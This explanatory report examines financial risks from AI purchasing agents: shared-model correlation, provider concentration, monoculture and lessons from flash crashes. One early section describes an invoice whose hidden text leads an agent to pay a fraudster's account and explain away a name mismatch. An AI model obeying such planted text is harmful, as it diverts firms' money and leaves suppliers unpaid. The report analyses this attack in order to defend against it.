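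A majority of the court held that the trades were binding and that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by cancelling them. Quoine argued that the buyers had made an obvious mistake and that B2C2 should not profit from it. Since no human had taken part in the sales, the judges asked what B2C2's programmer had known or believed between writing the program and the trades. He had set the high price as a precaution against market data failing, not to exploit anyone's mistake.

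That test suits software that always gives the same output for the same input, as the programs in the case did. It is much harder to apply to a language model, which may produce a deal that its developer never considered and that the model would not produce again. The model law's test, what each side could reasonably have expected, is easier to apply to such an agent. Firms can make it easier still by telling suppliers in advance what the agent may agree to, since a supplier that knows the limit can't reasonably rely on an order above it.

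### The invoice with new bank details

Once the firm has signed, it has to pay the right supplier. RUSI's example of the invoice with hidden text and new bank details shows how such an invoice can pass several reasonable checks. RUSI sets the agent's limit at £1,000 and leaves most other details open, so suppose the business is a bakery and the bill is for £840 of flour.

The agent first compares the invoice with the bakery's order and with the record of what arrived. If the fraudster has invented the bill, it should not match any delivery, and the agent can reject it. This check is weaker for services such as cleaning or software, where there is no delivery to record. It also fails if the fraudster has broken into the supplier's email and changed only the bank account on a genuine bill, because the flour, quantity and price are still correct.

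The agent follows the hidden text and prepares a payment to the new account, and the spending rule allows the payment. The bank may compare the supplier's name with the name on the account and send a warning, but this helps only if the agent's software treats the warning as a refusal. If the model is allowed to decide whether to proceed, the same hidden text could include a claim that the supplier recently changed its name, which would explain the mismatch.

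The owner clicked on nothing and was not shown the payment for approval. Her accounts show the flour as paid for, so she may not learn that the real supplier is unpaid until it asks for its money. It is legally disputed whether her earlier permission to settle invoices counts as consent to this payment, and the answer affects who repays her.

The bakery loses £840 if the agent uses the new details for only one bill. But if the agent saves them in the supplier's record, the payment for every later bill, including genuine ones, also goes to the fraudster. With weekly deliveries and a supplier that waits six weeks before complaining, the bakery would lose six payments totalling £5,040, each within the limit.

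The bakery can prevent this by separating permission to pay from permission to change where the money goes. The payment software would send money only to the account in the supplier's record. If the invoice listed a different account, the software would hold the bill until a person had phoned the supplier, using the phone number in the original contract rather than the one on the bill. The hidden text could still mislead the agent, but the agent could not redirect the payment. Someone would also have to make this call when a supplier really did change banks, which is rare for most small firms.

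### The same fraud against people

Criminals have stolen money this way for years without agents. In business email compromise, they take over or imitate an email account that the victim trusts and persuade someone to send a payment to the wrong place. The figures below come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), and the average losses are calculated from them.

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
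|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

This was the second most costly type of crime reported to the FBI's complaint centre in 2025, after investment fraud. Most of the money moved by wire transfer, according to CyberScoop. The figures cover only reported losses, and they include losses by home buyers as well as by firms paying suppliers, so they don't show how much false invoices cost.

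Even so, the average loss is far above the bakery's £1,000 limit. An employee who can send $123,000 because of an email has much more authority than RUSI's agent. If firms replaced such employees with agents that had low spending limits, each successful deception would probably cost less, but firms that gave agents the same authority to save time would lose that advantage.

Because software doesn't get tired, an agent can also check every payee every time, comparing the account with the supplier's record, earlier payments and reports of fraud. Two cases from 2025 show how reports of fraud can help. In March, a home buyer in Missouri received false instructions to send more than $1.3 million, and the FBI had the receiving account frozen. In April, a city government office in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised the account from the first case and contacted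 the sending bank, which recalled the money.

These checks don't require a language model, however. A firm could make its accounting software apply them to payments that people enter, and a bookkeeper would benefit from them as much as an agent would. An agent should therefore be compared with a person who has the same checks. The agent's remaining advantage is that it can compare every line of every bill with the order, while a clerk with 300 invoices might have time to check only the largest.

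Agents would be more vulnerable than human bookkeepers to text that people can't see, and they may lack knowledge that isn't recorded in a database. A bookkeeper might know that a flour supplier's owner always phones before changing anything, or notice that an email doesn't sound like him. Fraudsters can also send one altered invoice to thousands of agents for almost nothing.

A larger number of false invoices could outweigh a lower success rate. Suppose, for illustration, that fraudsters fool a bookkeeper once in 100 attempts and an agent once in 1,000. If they send the agent twenty times as many false invoices, the agent's firm will pay twice as many of them as the bookkeeper's firm. A firm therefore needs to know the number of attempts as well as the share that succeed.

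Firms have long limited fraud by dividing the work, so that the person who orders goods doesn't also confirm their arrival and pay the bill. A single agent that does all three jobs removes this protection, because whoever controls it can create an order, record a delivery and send the money. Giving each job to a separate agent with its own permissions restores some of that protection. But separate agents may not be as independent as separate employees. When a bank relies on two employees to guard its cards and PINs, a thief has to corrupt each of them separately, whereas three agents built on the same model may all accept the same false invoice.

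## Why shared models and providers make failures coincide

Agents that share a language model can accept the same false invoice, even if they work for unconnected firms and never communicate. A bakery in Leeds and a garage in Cardiff may buy their purchasing agents from different companies, but if both companies built on the same model, text that fools the bakery's agent may well fool the garage's.

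### What agents can have in common

Agents can share more than a model. If a protocol has a gap in its rules, every agent that relies on it has the same gap. Faults in a software kit spread in the same way, as they did with x402. Agents may also use the same tool, such as a service that checks suppliers' bank details, or the same source of data, such as a search engine that lists a copycat shop. Davidovic and Tourpe also trace correlated behaviour partly to shared objectives. If thousands of agents all try to keep their firms' cash until a bill falls due, they will tend to pay at the same time, whichever models they use.

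What agents share affects how they fail. A shared model tends to produce the same wrong decision in many firms. If the firms' agents rely on the same tool and it breaks, all their payments may stop. False data can mislead agents that run on different models, so switching model providers gives a firm little protection against it.

### A risk that more agents don't dilute

An insurer that covers 10,000 houses against burglary can predict its yearly bill fairly well, because most burglaries have separate causes, so good and bad luck roughly cancel out. It can't do this for flood cover if all the houses stand beside one river. The average cost per house may be the same, but the insurer pays almost nothing in most years and then pays for all the houses at once.

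A short formula captures the difference. Suppose there are N agents, and each fails in a given month with probability p. Let r be the correlation between the failures of any two agents. It is 0 if one agent's failure tells us nothing about another's, and 1 if they always fail together. The variance of the share of agents that fail, which measures how widely that share swings around its average, is:

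p(1 − p)[1/N + r(1 − 1/N)]

We can derive it by counting each failure as 1 and each success as 0. Each of the N agents contributes a variance of p(1 − p). Each pair contributes a covariance of r × p(1 − p), and there are N(N − 1) pairs, counting each in both directions. Adding these gives the variance of the number of failures, and dividing by N² gives the variance of the share.

As N grows, the variance falls towards p(1 − p)r but never below it. Adding agents helps only because their individual bad luck averages out. The remaining variance comes from causes the agents share, which an extra agent with the same weakness can't cancel.

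Even a weak correlation greatly increases the variation in the share of agents that fail, especially when there are many agents. With p at 2% and no correlation, the standard deviation of that share (the square root of the variance) is 1.4 percentage points for 100 agents and 0.014 points for a million. With a correlation of 0.05, it is 3.4 points for 100 agents and 3.1 points for a million.

### Ten thousand firms

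In a hypothetical economy of 10,000 firms, a clerk at each firm pays the suppliers. Each clerk has a 2% chance of being deceived by fraudsters in any month, independently of the others, so about 200 firms lose money each month. The standard deviation is 14 firms, and a month with more than 250 victims would occur only once in several centuries.

The firms then replace their clerks with agents. In an ordinary month, 0.3% of the agents fail, so 30 firms lose money. But each month there is a 0.2% chance that someone exploits a flaw the agents share, in which case 60% of them fail. The average is 0.998 × 30 + 0.002 × 6,000, or about 42 firms a month, nearly 80% fewer than with the clerks. However, about once every 42 years, 6,000 firms lose money in the same month.

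For any one firm, the agent is the better choice because it cuts the monthly risk from 2% to 0.42%, but agents make the economy more fragile. A bank that has to trace the payments and answer the calls might prefer the clerks, because it could plan for 200 victims every month but could hardly keep enough staff for 6,000 at once.

These assumptions imply a correlation of about 0.17 between agents and a standard deviation of 267 firms, 19 times that of the clerks. Dividing the number of agents, N, by 1 + (N − 1)r, where r is the correlation, gives the number of independent agents that would produce the same variance. The 10,000 agents therefore spread risk only about as well as six independent ones would.

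Both figures are hard to measure. A researcher who saw only ordinary months would estimate the correlation at about zero. There is an 89% chance that the first five years would contain no bad month, in which case the agents' record over that time would look nearly seven times better than the clerks'. Firms would then have good evidence for delegating more, though none of it would concern the shared flaw.

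### How the result depends on the numbers

All these numbers are invented, and some changes to them reverse the conclusion.

| Assumptions about the agents | Average firms hit per month | Firms hit in a bad month | How often a bad month comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 42 | 6,000 | Once in 42 years |
| Someone exploits a shared flaw ten times as often | 149 | 6,000 | Once in 4 years |
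| The flaw fools 2% of agents, not 60% | 30 | 200 | Once in 42 years |
| Agents fail at 3% in ordinary months | 311 | 6,000 | Once in 42 years |
| Ten equal groups of firms use unrelated systems, each with its own flaw | 42 | About 630 | Once in 4 years |

If the flaw fools only 2% of agents, agents do better than the clerks on average and about as well in the bad month. If agents' failure rate in ordinary months is 3%, they do worse on both counts. Agents are safer on average but more fragile only when they are usually reliable and a shared flaw reaches many of them. With the other numbers unchanged, agents remain safer on average unless someone exploits such a flaw more than about once every three years.

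Splitting the firms into ten groups doesn't change the average number of losses, but it makes bad months ten times as frequent and the losses in each about a tenth as large. The split helps if 6,000 simultaneous losses cause more than ten times the damage of 600, which could happen if banks run out of staff to trace payments or suppliers run out of cash.

The example also understates how much clerks' failures can coincide. A new kind of scam can spread among people too, and clerks at different firms may have had the same poor training. If, in one month out of 500, a convincing story fooled 10% of clerks, that month would have 1,000 victims.

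The total loss depends as much on the size of each payment as on the number of victims. If each of the 6,000 firms lost £840, as the bakery did on its altered flour bill, the total would be about £5 million, or roughly a day and a half of ordinary British payment fraud. If each lost $123,000, the average reported loss from business email compromise in 2025, the total would be $738 million. Low spending limits can therefore keep even a widespread failure from becoming systemic.

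### How similar the models' mistakes are

In the example, every agent uses the same system. If firms chose different models, the correlation would depend on how often those models fail together.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. Competing providers may therefore offer less variety than the number of brands suggests.

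The same researchers tested how this similarity affects hiring by simulating a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. With 20 firms ranking at random, almost every applicant would get at least one interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got none. Buyers' agents could likewise all reject the same supplier, though some of the agreement is probably justified, since competent judges should all turn down a poor candidate.

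Asking several models to check each other may not help much either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer 98.4% of the time, but it was often outvoted. Weaker models probably also made the vote less accurate, so this doesn't show that a second opinion from an equally good model is worthless. Still, a firm that has three models approve each invoice shouldn't multiply their error rates together as if their errors were independent.

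The correlation in the formula measures whether agents fail at the same time, which is different from whether they agree on a wrong answer. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring this correlation in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades that the gap between a share's price and its true value could explain. The remaining parts were correlated across models, so averaging over any number of models could not cut their variance below about half that of a single model. The correlation was stronger between more capable models. Sharing a provider made no clear difference, but seven models give only 21 pairs to compare, so this is fairly weak evidence that the provider doesn't matter.

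Similar behaviour can also be useful. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that adding more AI traders brought the price closer to its true value when the traders had accurate information. But when every trader read the same false commentary, which claimed that the stated value was 25–30% too high, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with traders who bought and sold at random.

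Models seem to differ more when purchasing agents are under attack, which none of these studies tested. The false claims about discontinued products usually swayed one Google model but hardly ever swayed Claude Opus 5. Using a mix of those two models would limit the damage from that lie. But agents that run on the same model should fail together much more often, and the number of such agents depends on how many firms buy from the same provider.

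### How concentrated the providers are

In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England, three companies accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that financial firms reported using for AI. The top three model providers accounted for 44% of those reported, and the top three data providers for 33%. A third of the firms' uses of AI came from outside suppliers, up from 17% in 2022.

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites StatCounter data in which one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. Two randomly chosen users would therefore have a 66% chance of sharing a provider. Businesses that build products on language models spread their spending more widely. The paper also cites Menlo Ventures figures from December 2025, in which three providers received 88% of that spending, but the largest received only 40%.

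Neither figure measures purchasing agents, and two customers of one provider may use different models. But several products with different names may run on the same model, so counting products can understate concentration.

Firms that rely on clerks depend on shared providers too. Their accounting software may run in the same cloud that hosts other firms' agents, and in the British survey the supply of cloud services was much more concentrated than the supply of models. If that cloud went down, many firms could not pay suppliers, with or without agents. Agents add to the danger only where they create a new shared dependency or remove a fallback for an existing one, such as a clerk who knows how to place an order by phone.

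European and British authorities worry about both kinds of dependency. A scientific advisory report from the ESRB (2025), which monitors risks across the EU's financial system, warned that a small number of AI providers could become single points of failure and that similar models could expose many firms to the same losses. According to a summary by UK Finance (2026), the Bank of England said in July 2026 that an operator could disrupt many firms by shutting down a shared service as a precaution, even if no attack had succeeded. In the invented economy, such a shutdown might save 6,000 firms from fraud but leave all 10,000 temporarily unable to pay their bills.

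### Where concentration did not raise the risk

Kohli also tested what concentration does in a simulated stock market. Each investor's AI agent forms a view of 20 shares, decides how much of each to hold, checks the risk and trades. Some agents also automatically sell shares when prices become volatile or the investor has lost a certain amount. Kohli based the simulation on 33 years of American share prices and used earlier studies, including that of Ross and colleagues, to set how similar the models are.

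When one provider was as dominant as in the chatbot figures, the views of millions of agents varied only as much as those of two independent investors. With many small providers, the equivalent number of independent investors rose only to about 3.5, because the models were alike.

This did not make market-wide selling measurably worse. Kohli measured the worst 1% of five-day price falls that the agents caused. Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones changed this measure by 0.2%, well within the margin of error. An agent that dislikes one share usually sells it to buy another, so agents with similar views mostly moved money between shares. The large falls came from the automatic selling rules, which made many agents cut their holdings at once, whichever model they used. When Kohli varied the settings of those rules between investors, the measure fell by 52%.

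Concentration among providers mattered a lot when one of them failed. Kohli made one provider's agents falsely pessimistic for five days and measured how far this pushed the market down.

| Agents that received the false view | Largest fall it caused |
|---|---|
| One of ten equal providers (10% of agents) | 0.19% |
| The largest business provider (40%) | 0.67% |
| The dominant chatbot provider (80%) | 1.05% |
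| All providers, with one dominant | 1.22% |
| All providers, with ten equal | 1.28% |

Having ten equal providers greatly reduced the damage when one of them was at fault, but made no real difference when they all received the same false information.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a mathematical study by two Federal Reserve staff members writing in a personal capacity, places more emphasis on the model itself. It shows, much as the formula does, that a fault in a shared model sets a minimum level of risk that adding agents cannot reduce. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that authorities need to limit dependence on any single model before something goes wrong. Their numbers are illustrative, and Kohli's results suggest that this advice is incomplete, because agents with different models can still follow the same rule.

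For purchasing, both cases seem possible. If thousands of agents come to prefer one flour mill to another, the first mill runs short and the second loses its customers, but bakeries together still buy about the same amount of flour. That resembles the movement between shares. A flaw that makes agents pay false invoices resembles the compromised provider, and the provider's market share largely determines how many firms lose money. A rule that makes every agent stop paying when a fraud score passes some threshold resembles the automatic selling, and using different models would do little to prevent the agents from all stopping at once.

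The simulation is weaker evidence about real agents than its precise figures suggest. Kohli's agents follow programmed rules and don't run on language models, the 20 shares all belong to large American companies, and no data yet exist on AI agents trading at this scale. A randomly timed fault also leaves out attackers' incentives. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a criminal who finds a flaw in a widely used model can rob more firms for about the same effort, so a model's popularity may make an attack more likely as well as more damaging.

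### When a better shared algorithm leads to worse choices

Sharing an algorithm can do harm even if nobody attacks it and it never breaks. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove this for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's own judgement. Under fairly mild conditions, there is some level of accuracy at which both firms do best to adopt the algorithm, yet they hire weaker candidates on average than if neither had.

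The same reasoning applies to choosing suppliers. Suppose two bakeries each need a flour supplier, and only one of the three available is reliable. Each supplier can take one new customer, and the bakeries choose in random order. The table gives invented odds for where each method ranks the reliable supplier.

| Method | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bakery's own judgement | 60% | 20% | 20% |
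| The shared algorithm | 70% | 16% | 14% |

If both bakeries use the algorithm, they take the top two names on one list, and one of them gets the reliable supplier 86% of the time. If they judge for themselves, the first to choose finds it 60% of the time. When the first misses it, the second uses its own list and finds it 70% of the time, so one of them gets the reliable supplier 88% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7). The less accurate method does better because the second bakery doesn't repeat the first one's mistake. But each bakery improves its own chances by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other does.

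The loss is small, and it disappears if the algorithm improves a little. If the algorithm put the reliable supplier last only 10% of the time, sharing it would succeed in 90% of cases. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves open how large the loss could be in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model. As agents get better at judging suppliers, the loss is probably minor compared with the harm from a flaw that criminals can exploit.

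### One well-guarded system or many weaker ones

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made a similar argument about Microsoft Windows, which made up 94% of consumer operating system sales in the United States in 2002. The paper argued that this left most of the world's computers open to the same attacks at the same time. It cited Nimda and Slammer, two self-copying programs that spread quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the same weaknesses.

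The report distinguished spare capacity from variety. A second computer protects a firm if the first one breaks at random, but not if an attack can reach both. The same is true of a spare purchasing agent that runs on the same model as the first. The report's publisher, an industry association, had campaigned against Microsoft's dominance, though it said the researchers had reached their conclusions independently.

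Bruce Schneier, one of those researchers, later described flaws in the argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), an essay on his website. Identical software, unlike a field of identical potatoes, can be repaired after an attack begins. Variety also costs money, and a firm that knows one system well may protect it better than two systems it half understands. An attacker who needs only one way into a network can choose its weakest part, so adding a second system may make the firm less safe. In nature, protection comes from hundreds of varieties, but a firm can choose between perhaps two or three products, and Schneier writes that "two is little better than one".

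The point about the weakest part applies within a firm more than across an economy. If a bakery lets either of two agents pay its bills, a thief can pick the easier one. But if half of all bakeries use one agent and half use the other, a thief who finds a flaw in one agent can rob at most half of the bakeries. Each bakery has a reason to buy the better agent, though, and if most of them do, the result can be the concentration that Geer and colleagues feared.

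In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) proposed a compromise of using one system but having software automatically vary each copy. An attacker who has studied one copy then can't rely on the others having the same internal layout. It is less clear how to do this for a language model, because a misleading sentence works through its meaning, which an agent has to understand to do its job. In Kohli's simulation, adding random variation to each agent's views made the agents trade far more and did not reduce market-wide selling.

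Suppose that in the invented economy's bad month the attack spreads evenly over 30 days, reaching 2% of firms each day. A provider that blocks it everywhere after one day limits the damage to about 200 firms, no more than the clerks lost in a normal month. If ten providers each had to find and fix the same flaw separately, some would probably take longer. But a repair the next day protects no firms if the attacker sends every false invoice in the first hour.

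A provider may be able to block a known attack text within hours, but training a model to resist the whole type of attack takes longer and can change the model's other behavior. Providers may also have far more to repair. UK Finance reports that Anthropic used AI to help find 23,019 possible weaknesses in open-source software, and warns that pressure to install fixes faster leaves less time for testing and could itself cause outages.

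In July 2024, a faulty update to security software from the American company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* reports that two Canadian regulators used the outage as a case study of dependence on a few technology suppliers and put the financial losses at about $5.4 billion. That is about 1.8 times the losses that victims of business email compromise reported to the FBI in all of 2025, and the outage involved no attacker. If a company can send fixes to all its customers within an hour, a faulty update can break all their systems just as fast. Trying each update on a few customers first would catch many such faults, but everyone else would wait longer for urgent fixes.

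## What flash crashes show about speed and feedback

In financial markets, damage can grow because traders react to one another, whereas a faulty software update damages each computer it reaches whether or not others have already crashed. A flash crash is a sudden, steep fall in prices that mostly reverses within minutes. Flash crashes, and the failure of one broker's trading software, are well-documented cases of programs trading faster than people could follow. They are only a partial guide to what purchasing agents might do, because most purchases don't work like trades.

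### How selling causes more selling

Suppose a fund sells shares worth $1 million, which pushes the price down a little. Other investors have left stop-loss orders, instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. The drop triggers some of these orders, and the investors' software sells automatically. Those sales push the price down further, which triggers the next group of orders. Each round of this loop consists of a sale, the price drop it causes and the further sale that the drop triggers.

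Suppose each dollar of selling triggers k dollars of further selling. An initial sale of $1 triggers k dollars of sales, which trigger another k², and so on. The total is S = 1 + k + k² + … = 1 + kS, so S = 1/(1 − k) when k is below 1. If a $1 million sale starts the process, total selling reaches $2 million when k is 0.5 and $10 million when k is 0.9.

| k | Total after 5 further rounds | After 20 further rounds | Final total |
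|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1.97 million | $2.00 million | $2 million |
| 0.9 | $4.69 million | $8.91 million | $10 million |
| 1.0 | $6 million | $21 million | No limit |
| 1.1 | $7.72 million | $64.0 million | No limit |

If each dollar of selling triggers k dollars more, and k is 1 or more, the selling continues until something lowers k, such as new buyers or a pause in trading. In real markets, k varies with how far each sale moves the price and how much selling each fall triggers. If a $1 million sale lowers the price by 0.1%, and each 0.1% fall triggers $500,000 of automatic selling, k is 0.5. If buyers then leave and the same sale lowers the price by 0.2%, k rises to 1, even though the selling rules haven't changed.

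Time doesn't appear in the formula, so faster software doesn't by itself make the total larger, but it does leave people less time to interrupt the loop. Twenty rounds take almost three weeks at one a day and 20 seconds at one a second. Feedback can also happen without very fast software. In its November 2026 report, the Bank of England said that hedge funds cutting back positions financed with borrowed money seemed to have contributed to a rise in French government bond yields.

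### A $4.1 billion sale on 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. New York time on 6 May 2010, an American mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The fund was selling to protect the shares it held against a fall in prices. Bad news from Europe had already unsettled the market.

The fund used a program set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. For an earlier sale of this size, the fund had combined manual trading with programs that also factored in price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. This time the whole sale took about twenty minutes.

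A volume target is meant to stop a large seller from swamping a quiet market, but volume can rise without new demand. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2010) examined the records of every regular E-mini trade that day. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought contracts from investors who were selling and then resold them, often to one another. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post about the official investigation, describes the resulting loop, in which selling raised the volume and the higher volume made the fund's program sell faster.

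The strength of that loop can be roughly estimated. If traders resold each of the fund's contracts m times within a minute, each sale would add 1 + m to the volume, and the program would respond by selling 9% of that amount. So k would be 0.09(1 + m), which is 0.54 with five resales. The volume loop would run away by itself only if k reached 1, which would take very heavy reselling, about ten resales per contract. But falling prices could trigger other selling at the same time.

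There were also too few buyers who would hold what they bought. During the 13 minutes of falling prices, investors reducing their holdings sold a net total of over 80,000 contracts, while those adding to their holdings bought a net total of only about 50,000. The 16 high-frequency accounts took part in almost a third of the day's trading but rarely held more than 3,000 contracts, so they could absorb little of the difference.

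By 2:45:28 the price had fallen by more than 6%. The next trade would have lowered it sharply again, so an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped all E-mini trades for five seconds, during which traders could still enter, change and cancel orders. Five seconds after trading resumed, the price began to climb, and by 3:06 it was almost back to its 2:32 level.

### What caused the fall and the recovery

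CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with giving traders time to enter new orders. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, were less sure. They found that public reports of trades in a large fund tracking the same index had become increasingly delayed. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. The pause, the labels or both may have brought buyers back, so the episode is weaker evidence for short pauses than its timing suggests.

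Regulators and the exchange also disagreed about the fund's role. The staff of the two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), blamed the crash on the fund's large sale combined with an already nervous market. CME Group defended the fund's trading as legitimate. It pointed out that the fund made less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and sold more than half its contracts while the price was rising.

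CME Group had an interest in defending its own market, but its figures are compatible with the regulators' account, because the first sale in a strong feedback loop may be a small part of the total. With k at 0.9, it is a tenth. Aldrich and colleagues also found the regulators' explanation consistent with order data recorded to the millisecond. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse, even though they traded in much the same way as on the previous three days. A strategy that looked harmless in an ordinary week therefore added to the damage when selling pressure was unusually high.

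### False orders and a false news report

In 2015, American authorities also accused Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, of contributing to the crash. He had engaged in spoofing, placing orders he intended to cancel in order to give a false impression of supply or demand. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his false orders on the day of the crash were worth about $170 million to over $200 million and made up 20–29% of all visible sell orders. A court ordered him to pay more than $38 million, and he pleaded guilty in a related criminal case.

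Sarao cancelled those orders at 2:40 p.m., shortly before the steepest part of the fall. The court found that the orders had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders, which regulators thought had helped to drive buyers away. Aldrich and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, because in their data, orders so far from the current price had little or no relation to later price movements. The court's findings don't settle the dispute, because Sarao accepted them in an agreement that avoided a trial.

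The evidence that Sarao's false orders had smaller effects is stronger. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) says that many firms' programs read the list of outstanding orders and trade on any imbalance. While Sarao's main spoofing program was running, the price fell on average by slightly more than the smallest possible step, which is worth $12.50 a contract. He used the program 3,653 times over about five years and made at least $9.7 million from it, or about $2,600 each time. False information can therefore be profitable for years without causing a visible crisis.

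Attackers can also use a false news report to move a market. On 23 April 2013, they took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press news agency and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's website, lists the market's reaction as a flash crash. The attackers didn't have to break into an exchange or a trader's account, because many traders and their software relied on the news agency's posts.

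Checking the sender would not have shown that the message was false, because it came from the agency's real account, just as the false orders at Bangladesh Bank came with real credentials. Waiting for a second source would have been safer, as long as that source wasn't repeating the first. AI purchasing agents may face the same problem. If a hijacked news account reported a fire at a flour mill, thousands of bakeries' agents might move their orders to another mill before the first one could deny the report. Human buyers would react too, but probably over hours and after a few phone calls.

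### A thin market at midnight

Shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell by about 9% against the dollar and then recovered most of the loss. In its *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017), the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, found no single cause. It considered the time of day a significant factor, because few people were trading pounds then.

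It also pointed to stop-loss orders and to banks hedging against losses on options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price. A bank that loses money on its options when the pound falls can offset the loss by selling pounds, but it may have to sell more each time the price drops. Each sale moved the price further because trading was thin at that hour, and the stop-loss orders and option hedges made each fall trigger more selling. Both effects raise k, so around midnight a crash could start from a sale that would have had little effect at noon.

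Salmon (2017), in *Market Functioning*, a speech by the Bank of England's head of markets, said that human and automated traders both withdrew when prices became unexpectedly volatile. The FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* likewise found that investment banks and other dealers made sterling's fall worse by leaving the market. More than a year after the crash, nobody could say precisely what had started it.

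Pausing trading on one exchange is of limited use in a currency market, because banks trade on many platforms and directly with one another. Even the size of the pound's fall is uncertain. Pound Sterling Live's *Flash crash of the Pound* gives the lowest price as $1.06 or $1.12, depending on who supplied the data.

The 2010 crash had already shown how trading can continue elsewhere when one exchange pauses it. At 2:46:10 p.m., the New York Stock Exchange restricted automatic trading in the consulting firm Accenture. According to CME Group, orders for Accenture and other restricted shares moved to venues that may have had fewer buyers, and the prices kept falling. Accenture's shares fell from $39.98 to one cent by 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. Trades at one cent were possible because some dealers kept placeholder bids at very low prices, which they never expected anyone to accept.

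### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American brokerage firm, nearly went bankrupt without a market-wide crash. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its software began processing 212 small customer orders. The SEC found that over the next 45 minutes the software sent millions of unintended orders and completed over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. That is about 19,000 trades for each customer order, at a rate of about 1,500 trades a second. Knight lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

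Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a case summary for law students, describes how orders that reached one of Knight's servers activated old code that should no longer have been in use. The system had sent emails that would have revealed the problem, but they weren't designed as alerts and nobody reviewed them before the market opened. Knight's risk-monitoring tool wasn't connected to the software that sent the orders, so it couldn't stop them when losses passed the firm's limit. The orders kept going out while Knight's engineers looked for the fault.

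Knight's software kept repeating a mistake regardless of how other traders reacted, though their reactions may have added to the losses. An automatic limit could have contained the error. If trading had stopped after one minute, the loss at the average rate would have been about $10 million. The SEC (2013) charged Knight with failing to have adequate safeguards, and the firm paid $12 million to settle. Earlier that year, the CFTC's *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013) had argued more broadly that firms and regulators had to re-evaluate controls that depended on human judgement and speed.

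### Traders built on language models

The programs in these events followed fixed rules. A trader built on a language model might notice that a price of one cent makes no sense and refuse to sell. It might also read a false report and invent a persuasive reason to sell. So far, the evidence on whether such traders would weaken or strengthen feedback comes from simulations.

According to Clayton's summary in the newsletter *Paper of the Day*, *Can Large Language Models Trade?* describes an artificial stock market in which language models placed orders and could follow set strategies, but occasionally drove prices into bubbles. Ross and colleagues' simulated traders likewise mispriced shares badly when they all read the same false commentary. Shared selling rules caused the large falls in Kohli's simulation, so a firm that replaces its trading program with a language model but keeps the same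 stop-loss rule may keep much of the feedback between falling prices and selling.

In June 2026 the BIS Innovation Hub launched *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and the Bundesbank. It will compare portfolio managers that run on language models with others that follow simple rules in a simulated market. Researchers will observe how both kinds interpret information, divide their money and respond to constraints under the same controlled conditions. They also want to learn what makes the agents more or less likely to make similar decisions, what happens under stress, and whether outside intervention can change the agents' behaviour.

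The comparison with rule-based managers is useful because rules can cause crashes too. If both kinds of manager sold together under stress, the language model would not be the main problem. But the project is still under way, and it studies how agents choose investments, not how they pay bills. In PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said such work could also explore how to make agents' goals take account of public policy. Such agents would differ from the programs of 2010, which pursued only their owners' goals.

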